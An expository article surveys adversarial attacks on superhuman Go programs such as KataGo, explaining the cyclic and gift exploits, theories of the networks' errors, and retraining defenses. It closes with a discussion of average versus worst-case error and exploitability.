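The adversary's win rate fell as KataGo searched more, but KataGo may not have been evaluating the rings any better. The adversary predicted replies as if KataGo did not search, so its predictions became less accurate with more search. KataGo may also have formed fewer rings when it searched more. Wang and colleagues compare this second possibility to a person who hates mushrooms and is therefore less likely to eat a poisonous one, but may be no better at recognizing it.

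To separate these effects, the team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with about 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo then searched the same positions again with more visits. It chose a winning move in two of the ten at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000. Longer searches therefore improved its choice of moves, and ordinary users could run searches of this length.

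An attacker can respond by setting traps further ahead. The researchers compared 25 of the adversary's wins against fairly short searches with 25 wins against searches of 10 million visits. On average, KataGo's last chance to save the game came 6.4 moves before the ring could be captured in the first set and 8.4 moves before in the second. The fully trained adversary had apparently learned to set traps that KataGo would have to look further ahead to detect.

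The most extreme test used five positions from randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. Given a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five. These positions are probably harder than average, because they came only from games the attack had won. A billion visits is about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other, and even 10 million takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

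The win rates against long searches may also understate the danger, because the adversary used a crude model of its victim. It lost 9 of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and in 5 of those it reached a winning position but then failed to capture the ring. The researchers replayed these five positions with the adversary simulating some of KataGo's search. It found the winning move in two of them with only 10 simulated visits at each of KataGo's turns, and in all five with 100,000. Increasing the adversary's own search beyond 600 visits brought no benefit.

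### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero searched up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent).

These rates are low, but the adversary was at a serious disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies even though it was playing a different program. The best human players almost never beat programs of this strength, and a weaker version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

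People were much better than the adversary at using the attack against other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and expert player, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to use it without a computer's help. On the Go server KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a custom version of KataGo that was unconnected with the research team and was then the server's top-ranked bot. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

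Pelrine's procedure begins with a small group that the program will tend to surround. As the program's stones form a ring around the group, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside and secures its capture before the program defends it. The attacker must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and finally nine handicap stones, and won each time. A professional who received nine stones would be practically certain to beat any opponent, human or machine. In the nine-stone game, the bot's extra stones formed a ring around Pelrine's inner group from the start. Pelrine had encircled the ring by move 141, but left many gaps. The bot could easily have made the ring safe or captured important attacking stones, but did neither, and it resigned at move 227 after losing the ring.

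Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, without needing to run the victim's network to pick their moves. The attacker needs gray-box access to discover the weakness, but once the method is known, a person can use it against a program whose network is private.

### Why the adversary is a weak player

The adversary that beats KataGo loses to amateurs. A co-author who was a novice at Go played it twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Wang and colleagues also put it on KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public. The server ranked it around 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

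These results make it impossible to place all the players on a single scale of strength. The Elo system, which many games use to rate players, assumes that such a scale exists. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, the expected win rate is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A win rate of 97.3 percent against KataGo at 4,096 visits would put the adversary about 620 Elo points above it. Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with only 512 visits, compared with 3,845 for the top human at the time. That would give the adversary a rating above 5,100, and it should hardly ever lose to anyone, but the KGS games place it thousands of points lower.

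The test against people may have been unfair to the adversary, because it chose its moves by predicting what KataGo would do, and humans play differently. Wang and colleagues concede this but doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since the adversary also has trouble with some other versions of KataGo.

One of these, a small network from early in KataGo's training, often survived even though it is far weaker than the networks that the adversary beats. The team's expert looked at games from the middle of the adversary's training and concluded that the small network probably didn't see the traps either. When far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack. The strong network used those turns to gain more points elsewhere.

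### Beating KataGo with and without good play

Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul in July 2026. He won with ordinary good play and a head start of two handicap stones.

The conditions gave Shin other advantages. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) that he had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards, had to move within 20 seconds, and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin still lost the first game. KataGo's unusual opening upset his preparation, and a small slip at move 90 forced him to attack White's stones in the center, but the attack failed.

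In the second game, Shin played the "flying dagger" opening. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he wanted a long opening sequence that would fill much of the board and leave KataGo less room to catch up. His two-stone handicap was worth about 17 points, and he won by 4.5. In the third game, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin mostly avoided fighting and built secure territory. He started with an estimated lead of 18.5 points and won by 11.5. In both wins, KataGo narrowed his lead but ran out of room to overtake him.

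People had beaten KataGo with the cyclic attack before Shin won, which PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* overlooks when it calls him the first human to defeat the program. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, makes the narrower and more accurate claim that he is the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, with the two-stone handicap.

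Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone handicap against KataGo, while Pelrine, who is not a professional of that class, could give it nine stones. They played different versions of KataGo on different hardware, so the eleven-stone gap is approximate. By 2026, KataGo's training had also included ring positions for more than three years. Shin's match did not test whether that training had worked, because he did not try to make KataGo form a ring.

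A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, said during a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb," according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Ke said that this takes no real strength and relies on a bug. He explained that researchers had first used a very weak AI to beat a strong one, and then found that people could do it too, even after giving the program nine stones. He said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug at the time.

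His account closely matches the work of Wang and colleagues and he was probably describing it, so it should not count as independent evidence. His claim about AlphaGo is plausible because related programs have the weakness, but DeepMind retired AlphaGo after that match and nobody has tried the attack on it.

Describing the attack as "playing dumb" also leaves out most of the skill involved. Wang and colleagues tested programs that played at random, kept to the edge of the board, filled it in a spiral or copied KataGo's moves in mirror image. Against the patched KataGo, the mirror strategy won very occasionally and the others never won, even when KataGo did not search at all.

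## Why KataGo misjudges these positions, and what retraining has fixed

KataGo loses to the cyclic attack because its network rates a doomed ring of stones as safe, often with more than 99 percent confidence until a move or so before the capture. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this error, most of which suggest a way to retrain or rebuild the program.

### Confidence in a lost position

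Wang and colleagues measured the error in KataGo's win estimates with the same kind of logarithmic penalty that is used to train its value head. The penalty for an estimate of 50 percent is 0.69 whoever wins. For an estimate of 99 percent, it is 0.01 if the favored player wins and 4.6 if that player loses.

In games that KataGo lost with 4,096 visits, its average penalty stayed above the level of ordinary self-play and came close to it only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. In some games, the estimate also swung back and forth before settling. In one randomly chosen game, it did so between moves 248 and 272, during a fight in which the players took turns capturing on the same spot.

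Wang and colleagues then looked for the error inside the network. They compared two positions that differ by a single stone, one where KataGo's stones form a closed ring and one where the ring is broken. The network processes a position in a series of layers, each made up of many channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. The two positions produced similar numbers up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26.

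The researchers also ran the ring position through a later KataGo network that had trained on such positions. It differed from the original network most in the same few channels that had changed most when the ring was broken, and in much the same way. Retraining seems to have changed the part of the network that responds to rings. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't show what those channels calculate or why the original network misjudged the position.

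### A local rule that fails on rings

According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about the attack, KataGo's developer Wu has suggested that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works on groups that branch like a tree but fails when the stones form a loop.

The theory is plausible because KataGo's network was convolutional. A convolutional layer updates each point of the board using the points close to it, so information about a large group has to spread from stone to stone over many layers. (KataGo also has some steps that summarize the whole board.)

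An invented counting rule shows how a loop could cause trouble. Suppose that every stone in a group touches one liberty of its own. In each round, every stone sends each neighbor a number, which is 1 for its own liberty plus whatever its other neighbor sent it in the round before. A stone's estimate for the group is 1 plus the numbers it has just received. In a straight line of 20 stones, every stone has the right total, 20, after 19 rounds. In a closed ring of 20 stones, the numbers keep going around and the rule counts the same liberties again. After $t$ rounds, each stone's estimate is

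$$1 + 2t$$

which is 39 after 19 rounds, almost twice the true number. A network that used such a rule would think rings were much safer than they are.

The post's author doubts that this fully explains the error, because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems that involve liberties inside a group. KataGo's input also already marks every group with only one, two or three liberties. A wrong count therefore can't explain why the network still rates a ring as safe when the ring has only a few liberties left, unless the network has learned to ignore those marks for groups it rates as alive.

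The best test of the theory is to change the type of network. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, built a Go program around a vision transformer, in which every layer can combine information from any two points on the board. They trained it from scratch for 563 processor-days, using only games it played against itself, so it could not have picked up the weakness by copying a convolutional program's games.

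With 32,768 visits per move, the transformer played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, a page on the research team's website, calls it "just shy of superhuman."

The transformer had the same weakness as the convolutional versions of KataGo. The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against those versions, won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. This adversary loses to amateurs, so it is unlikely to have won those few games by playing well. After further training against the transformer, it won 78 percent of games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, though it tended to put a smaller group inside and to leave less open space on the board. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

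The 78 percent win rate is not directly comparable with the results against KataGo. The transformer was a weaker player with far less training, and the adversary's total training, including its training against KataGo, used more than four times as much compute as the transformer's. But the way the transformer lost shows that a program can have the weakness without convolutional layers. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid it.

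The type of network may still affect how serious the weakness is. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one of seven convolutional and three transformer blocks. They tested both on 24 of the cyclic adversary's recorded games. The mixed network, which was also the stronger player, lowered what they call the attack probability from 70 to 24 percent and cut the error in recognizing circular patterns by more than half.

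That is a large improvement, but the recorded games came from an attack on a different program. Ju and colleagues did not report training a new adversary against the mixed network, so the result shows only that the network performs better against an existing attack.

### Too few examples

Wu has since put more weight on the training data. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the work of Tseng and colleagues, he explains that rings are rare in self-play and come in a huge number of varieties. The ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and with or without an eye. The group inside it can be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring may be racing to capture a group outside it, and each group involved can have few or many liberties. Just ten such features with two possibilities each would give 1,024 kinds of ring.

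Wu thinks that what the network learns about large groups in ordinary games does not carry over well enough to rings. If so, the network would have many separate flaws, including some in positions that people find simple. An adversary would find one or two more or less by chance and keep using them, because it has little reason to look for others once it is winning.

If this is right, training on certain kinds of ring should fix those kinds and leave others unfixed. KataGo's official training provides a test, because it has included some ring positions since December 2022. The first were written by hand, based on the original adversary's strategy. As Go players online found other rings that fooled the program, the developers added those too, and the share of self-play games that started from such positions grew from 0.08 percent to a few tenths of a percent. By KataGo's count, volunteers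 recently contributed about 400,000 training games in a week, of which 0.08 percent would be roughly 330.

This stopped the original attack. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against KataGo's newest 60-block network, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor-days against the retrained networks. It then won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5 percent of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

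Tseng and colleagues did the same with KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had more than twice as much of this training. The table shows the results for all three. The last column compares the total computation used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the computation used to train the KataGo network.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training, as a share of KataGo's |
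|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, central group | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, central group | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, large oblong ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, large oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The cyclic adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the adversary's strategy narrowed because retraining had left fewer kinds of ring that worked.

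In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 percent. The gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91 percent to zero in 200 games.

The researchers then trained the May 2023 adversary against the new network for another 293 processor-days, less than 1 percent of the computation used to train that network. This produced the attack with the large oblong ring, which still won more than half its games at 65,536 visits. They stopped training while its win rate was still rising, because games against long searches had come to require too much computation.

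These results fit Wu's account well, since the retrained networks learned to handle the rings they had practiced on and kept failing on new ones. But people need far fewer examples. Tseng and colleagues point out that someone who knows how to beat one of these attacks almost certainly knows how to beat them all. In each case, a human player could capture the small group inside the ring before the adversary captured the ring. So the failures come partly from a shortage of examples and partly from the network learning much less from each example than a person does.

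### The gift attack

The gift attack does not use a ring at all. It depends on superko, the strict version of the rule against repeating positions.

Suppose White has one nearly surrounded stone and adds a second one next to it. Black captures both by playing a single stone, and White then captures that stone by playing where the first white stone was. The board now looks the same as it did before White added the second stone, so superko forbids White's last move. Go players call this sequence "sending two, returning one."

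In the gift attack, KataGo unnecessarily adds a second stone. The adversary captures both stones, and superko stops KataGo from recapturing. One of the adversary's dead groups then revives, which is disastrous for KataGo. The mistake is strange because KataGo's training games included superko, and its input marks the moves that superko forbids. Even if the recapture had been legal, KataGo would have gained nothing from the sequence.

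Wu's best guess, in his comment on *Beyond the Board*, is that the network learned that the shape in the gift attack is safe and missed the rare exception. Similar shapes are fairly common in real games, but the stones usually go down in a different order and the shape is harmless. The choice of superko rule affects the right move in only a tiny fraction of positions. When Wu changed the superko setting in the gift positions, the network's predictions stayed the same.

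A network can train on many examples of a shape and still fail when an unusual sequence of moves changes the shape's meaning. After Tseng and colleagues reported the attack, Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions. The flaw probably existed long before anyone trained an adversary that could find it.

Search fixes this mistake more easily than the misjudged rings, because KataGo has to look only two or three moves ahead. The gift adversary did much worse when KataGo used more visits. *Adversarial policies in Go* adds that people find the attack hard to learn and that it requires more precise play when KataGo uses more visits. Pelrine, the expert on both research teams, did win a game with it against the December 2023 network playing without search.

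### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's developers added new ring positions only when someone found them. Tseng and colleagues tried to speed this up by training an attacker and a defender in turn, hoping the attacker would eventually stop finding new attacks.

They started with the 2022 KataGo network that Wang and colleagues had attacked, and with the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until its win rate stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the adversary, more than 200 times the share that the official training had first given to ring positions. The rest were ordinary self-play games, meant to preserve its general strength.

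With 256 visits, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the adversary it was training against, and it could usually beat all the earlier adversaries too. But it rarely reached 100 percent, and it remained vulnerable when it used very little search. The nine rounds of defense took 282 processor-days.

The nine rounds of attack took 5,114 processor-days, about 18 times as much. Every adversary still used rings, but the details varied. The second put a very large group inside the ring. The fourth, fifth and sixth first claimed territory of their own and then let KataGo cut off a small group at its edge, which formed the ring. The seventh and eighth built an inner group that involved one or more fights over repeated captures. The ninth used a small diamond of stones, which KataGo surrounded with a square.

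A person would see these as the same trick and find them all equally easy to stop. But the ninth adversary beat the final version of KataGo in 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. All the training behind this adversary took 26 percent as much computation as the training behind that version of KataGo.

A real attacker would probably not have taken part in the earlier rounds. To test the defense against such an attacker, Tseng and colleagues took an early adversary that had not yet discovered rings and trained it only against the final KataGo. This adversary also learned to use a ring. They call it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning in groups with only one liberty left.

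The atari adversary gets KataGo to make bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones that face each other across two empty points. If the enemy plays on one of these points, the owner connects the pairs by playing on the other, so players normally regard the shape as a strong connection. In a game described in *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, KataGo makes such joints on moves 24, 28 and 52, and by move 102 it has a large ring.

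The adversary then surrounds the ring and threatens to split one of the joints. KataGo could save the ring by capturing any of several stones that the adversary has left with one liberty. Instead, it connects the joint, which fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole group.

Training this adversary took less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the final KataGo. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, and further training did not help. Another new adversary, which was trained from the original cyclic adversary and passed on its first few turns, won 91 percent at 512 visits and 5 percent at 4,096. The original adversary had beaten the undefended network almost every time at 4,096 visits.

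Iterated training therefore gave KataGo some protection against newcomers when it searched for long enough. But the ninth adversary still won most of its games at the same 4,096 visits. If the researchers had tested the defense only against the two newcomers, they might have concluded that moderate search made KataGo secure.

The defense also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, a risk the researchers had accepted in advance. When the final KataGo played the undefended network from 2022, with 4,096 visits each, the older network won 66 percent of the games. By the Elo formula, that is a gap of about 115 points.

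Nine rounds are too few to show that new attacks can always be found. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries trained only against KataGo using short searches and were fairly weak, possibly because they got stuck refining a poor strategy. In the rounds that followed, KataGo trained against opponents that could not exploit it well. The experiment ended when the computing budget ran out, and the adversaries had used most of it.

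### Learning from an identical opponent

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the weakness. The transformer and all the open-source Go programs known to have the weakness learned mainly by playing against themselves.

Self-play could preserve an error because both players share it. Suppose the network wrongly rates a ring as safe. The opponent plays elsewhere because the network predicts that an attack would fail, and the ring's owner leaves it undefended for the same reason. The ring survives, and its owner may win. The value head then trains on a result that seems to confirm the error. Random moves would occasionally start an attack on the ring, but capturing it takes a long series of good moves, most of which the network rates as useless.

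Wang and colleagues note that idealized versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In one such version, each player repeatedly finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. KataGo's network, however, only learns to imitate the program's own search, and the program never looks for the opponent best able to exploit it.

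The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. The explanation fits the programs that have the weakness, and it became more plausible when the transformer turned out to have the weakness without convolutional layers. But Ju and colleagues trained both of their 19-by-19 Go networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play, and the convolutional one still had an attack probability of 70 percent. Self-play is therefore probably not necessary for the weakness either. Strong human players rarely make these rings, so a shortage of examples could explain the weakness in networks trained with or without self-play.

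In the nine-round experiment, KataGo played a very different opponent in almost a fifth of its training games and still failed to learn a general defense. This only partly tests whether varied opponents help, because KataGo faced just one such opponent at a time. A larger and more varied group might have worked better.

Several training methods use such a group or aim more directly at an unexploitable strategy. Policy-space response oracles build a collection of players by repeatedly training a new one to beat a mixture of the existing ones. AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, learned in a league that included players trained to exploit the others. DeepNash learned the board game Stratego with a method designed to approach a Nash equilibrium.

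Tseng and colleagues suggest trying methods of this kind in Go, but nobody appears to have trained a superhuman Go program with one and then attacked it. Until someone does, it will be hard to tell whether the weakness comes from self-play or from how neural networks learn in general.

### How much safer the defenses made KataGo

"Robust" can mean different things, and the defenses do better by some standards than by others. Tseng and colleagues use three.

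Their strictest standard is that a program should not make game-losing mistakes that an ordinary human player would avoid. To apply it, they imagine an observer who knows where the program will go wrong and hands those decisions to a human without warning the human. None of the defended programs meets this standard, because even an amateur would avoid the losing moves almost every time.

Against the defended networks, attackers used more computation and won less often. The original adversary took 2,223 processor-days to train and won 97 percent of its games at 4,096 visits. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network had 3,671 processor-days of training and won 75 percent. The ninth adversary from the iterated training had 7,337 and won 59 percent.

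These totals are a fair estimate of the compute an attacker needs when starting from nothing. An attacker who already has an adversary can use much less, such as the 293 processor-days spent on the May 2024 network. The totals are also upper limits, because a better method of attack might need less compute.

The remaining standard is how well a program can correct its mistakes by searching longer. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues had each defended program play a copy of itself limited to 512 visits, and measured how fast the program's results improved as they increased its visits. Extra search helped the programs a good deal against the gift and atari adversaries. But the programs needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat the copies of themselves, even though those adversaries were much worse at Go.

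Stopping a known attack takes relatively little compute. In the iterated training, an average round of defense took about 31 processor-days, compared with 568 for a round of attack. KataGo's developers could therefore deal with a fixed set of attacks one by one. An adaptive attack is harder to stop because the attacker develops it after the defense is in place. The defender has to release a network, and the attacker can then study that exact version for as long as necessary.

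Tseng and colleagues still think that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on enough different attacks. This would require a much more efficient way to generate attacks or a network that learned more from each one. A program could also keep learning while people were attacking it, so that they no longer had a fixed target, but none of these experiments tested this.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

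KataGo has changed considerably since the last of these tests. In May 2024, its developers released a larger type of network. Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because running it would have required changes to their software. More large networks followed in 2026. At the end of July, the developers released the first official version of KataGo that supports transformers, and in late August they began switching self-play to them. In September, they reported that training was going well but the transformers were probably weaker than they should be because of training problems, which they were trying to fix.

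KataGo's release notes from April 2025 to May 2026, the latest of which is *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), don't mention rings. They mostly list bug fixes, support for more hardware and preparations for new types of network. One experimental feature, added in October 2025 and off by default, might help people who use KataGo to study games. If a user follows a line of play until KataGo finds a good move that it had missed, the program can use this discovery when the user goes back to an earlier position. This could help a user who already suspected that a ring was in danger, but in a match nobody would be there to guide KataGo to the right line.

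The results of Ju and colleagues suggest that switching to transformers may reduce the weakness, but the transformer built by Tseng and colleagues shows that the switch will not necessarily remove it. KataGo's rising ratings do not settle the question either, because they come from more than two million games between its own networks, which are unlikely to attack each other's rings.

Nobody appears to have published results from a new cyclic attack on any KataGo network released since May 2024, or a defense that has held up against newly trained adversaries. It is unknown whether the current transformers can still lose this way, or how much effort it would take to make them lose.

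## Average accuracy and the worst valid input

KataGo's ratings and an adder's accuracy scores are both averages. An average may be enough for someone who meets only ordinary inputs, but an opponent who chooses the input needs to find only one that the model gets wrong.

### Two measures of error

Let $D(x)$ be the probability that the data generator gives to an input $x$. Let $\ell(x)$ be 1 if the model's answer to $x$ fails the standard and 0 if it meets it. The average error is the chance of a wrong answer on an input drawn at random from the generator:

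$$\mathrm{err}_D = \sum_x D(x)\,\ell(x)$$

The worst-case error is the largest error on any input in the support:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\max} = \max_{x:\,D(x)>0} \ell(x)$$

When answers are simply right or wrong, the worst-case error is 0 if the model gets every input in the support right and 1 if it gets any wrong. The worst-case error is therefore 1 whether the average error is one in a thousand or one in a trillion, and only an average error of exactly zero rules out a failure.

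When errors vary in size, researchers can measure the gap between typical and worst-case error. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) trained networks to locate the joints of computer-generated people. The generator builds each scene from 49 numbers that control things like pose and furniture, and it never hides the person behind an object, so every image has an answer that a good model could find. Networks trained on images drawn uniformly from this generator had a median error of 16 millimeters. The worst images found in a long search had an average joint error of 742 millimeters, and the true worst case may be larger.

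### A carry through all ten columns

For example, a valid addition problem can be practically absent from training. In 5555555555 + 4444444448, the units add up to 13 and every other column adds up to 9, so the 1 carried from the units passes through all nine remaining columns.

Suppose the generator draws two random ten-digit strings, allowing leading zeros. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits in the units column, 45 add up to 10 or more and start a carry. In any other column, 10 of the 100 pairs add up to exactly 9 and pass it on. The chance of a carry that starts in the units and runs all the way through is therefore

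$$0.45 \times 0.1^9 = 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about 4.5 in ten billion. (The class of long carries that Quirke and colleagues put at three in ten thousand must be much broader.) A training set of 100 million problems would contain 0.045 of these on average, so there is a 96 percent chance that it would contain none. Yet 45 billion different problems have this property, and all of them are legal and in the support.

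An adder that got all 45 billion wrong and everything else right would have an average error of $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$, and it would almost certainly get a perfect score on a test of a million random questions.

The same method gives a probability of about 8.6 in ten thousand for a carry chain of exactly four columns in a five-digit sum. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) gives roughly 8.3 in ten thousand, and attributes its models' lower accuracy on long chains to the rarity of such chains.

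A model can have high average accuracy and still lack a skill the task requires. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied a one-layer network that was about 99 percent accurate but could not reliably pass a carry through consecutive columns. Given 555 + 446, it answered 901 instead of 1001. A carry passes through two or more columns in only about 1.35 percent of random five-digit sums, so this failure could account for nearly all of the network's errors.

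However, models do not always fail on inputs they have rarely seen. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes models that started with sums of up to ten digits and then trained on their own answers to longer ones, up to 19 digits. They could handle 20 carries in a row without having seen such a case. Models that wrote the answer from the last digit to the first were nearly perfect, while those that wrote it in the usual order were right about 80 percent of the time. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), models that scored above 97 percent on random sums also stayed mostly accurate when every column carried as much as possible, though their accuracy fell as they had to add more numbers. Finding out how a model handles a rare kind of input therefore requires testing it on that kind.

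### What a perfect test score shows

Suppose a model's average error is $\varepsilon$. The chance that it passes $N$ independent random tests without a single failure is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \approx e^{-\varepsilon N}$$

If the average error is $\varepsilon$, the probability of seeing no failures in $N$ tests falls to 5 percent when $\varepsilon N$ is about 3. So after $N$ tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the average error is below about $3/N$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had seen no complications with a new procedure. After 100 operations without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

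A perfect score on a million random sums shows only that the average error rate is below about three in a million. Lowering that bound to the frequency of full-length carries would take nearly 7 billion correct sums. Even then, the bound would apply only to inputs drawn from the same generator as the tests.

If a task is small enough, testing every valid input finds the worst-case error. At a million sums per second, checking all ten billion five-digit addition problems would take less than three hours, but checking all $10^{20}$ ten-digit problems would take about 3 million years.

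Go is far beyond this. Tromp and Farnebäck needed more than 250,000 processor-hours just to count its $2.1 \times 10^{170}$ or so legal positions. If a program misjudged one in a billion of them, it would misjudge

$$10^{-9} \times 2.1 \times 10^{170} \approx 2 \times 10^{161}$$

positions. Nobody knows the real share for KataGo, and most legal positions look nothing like a serious game. But a low average error does not even guarantee that the share is small. A program could misjudge most legal positions and still have an average error of one in a billion, as long as its generator almost never produced the ones it misjudged.

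### Random and guided search

A tester who draws inputs at random needs about $1/\varepsilon$ tries to find a failure, which is about 2.2 billion sums for the imaginary adder. Someone who suspects that long carries cause failures can write down a sum with a long carry on the first try.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured how much guidance helps testers find failures when nobody knows in advance where they are. In one test, a program had to keep a simulated human body standing. A typical trained program fell about once in 110,000 attempts. A tester choosing starting poses at random would need over 300,000 attempts, more than the program had used in training, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall.

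The researchers instead trained a second network to predict falls. They used falls from earlier, weaker versions of the program as examples, because the finished version fell too rarely to provide enough. They drew many starting poses from the usual distribution and ran the program only from the one that the predictor rated most dangerous. This method typically found a fall within 33 attempts, about 3,100 times faster than random testing. In a driving simulator, it found crashes about 200 times faster. Every starting condition still came from the distribution on which the researchers were judging the program.

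The method works only if the finished program fails in ways related to its predecessors' failures. Wang and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they trained their adversary first on early KataGo networks. Simply replaying old failures is less reliable. Uesato and colleagues also tried this, and it found no failures in one of the programs, because that program had learned to handle those particular poses but still fell from others.

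A guided search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety. Nugent and Deng point out that a search that eventually covers the whole input space will approach the worst case, but it may need arbitrarily many samples, and the searcher cannot tell when the search has reached the worst case.

### When users' inputs differ from the generator's

Average error can still be useful when people's inputs do not exactly match the generator. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability that a user submits $x$, and suppose that no input is more than $M$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $D$. Then

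$$\mathrm{err}_Q = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ell(x) \;\le\; \sum_x M\,D(x)\,\ell(x) = M\,\mathrm{err}_D$$

A shop might use the ten-digit adder only for prices ending in 99. One in 10,000 random problems has both numbers ending that way. If the shop's problems are otherwise random, each is 10,000 times as likely there as under the generator, so $M$ is 10,000. With an average error of $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$, the shop's error rate is then at most 4.5 in a million, whichever problems the adder gets wrong.

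An attacker who has found one bad sum can submit it every time. The generator gives that sum a probability of $10^{-20}$, so $M$ is $10^{20}$ and the bound on the error rate comes to 45 billion. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound is useless. The same happens with any attack that always succeeds. Its error rate is 1, so by the inequality

$$M \ge \frac{1}{\mathrm{err}_D}$$

Lowering the average error raises the $M$ that an attacker needs, but someone who can submit any legal input can make $M$ that large. The inequality still holds, but it is useful only when users choose their inputs without regard to where the model fails.

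Developers can reduce $M$ for a kind of input they have thought of. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes a generator that first picks the length of the carry chain, with every length equally likely, and then picks a random sum with a chain of that length. Ten-digit sums have eleven possible chain lengths, from 0 to 10, so a user who submits random sums with full-length carries has an $M$ of 11 under this generator, compared with 2.2 billion under the uniform one. A low average error on the new generator would therefore mean a low average error on sums with full-length carries. It would still not protect against someone who had found a particular such sum that the model gets wrong.

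Testers can also use the ratio between two distributions to estimate the average error from fewer attempts. Uesato and colleagues sampled dangerous starting poses more often than they would normally occur and weighted each fall by $D(x)/Q(x)$ to correct for this. They could then estimate how often the program would fall in normal use, to within a factor of three, from 15,000 attempts instead of 510,000. This method does not estimate the worst-case error.

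### Exploitability

In a game, the natural measure of the worst case is how badly a player does against the opponent best suited to beat it. A policy is a complete rule for choosing moves. Let $u(\sigma, \pi)$ be the average result that policy $\sigma$ gets against policy $\pi$, and let $v$ be the value of the game, meaning the result that perfect play guarantees. The exploitability of $\pi$ is

$$\max_{\sigma}\, u(\sigma,\pi) - v$$

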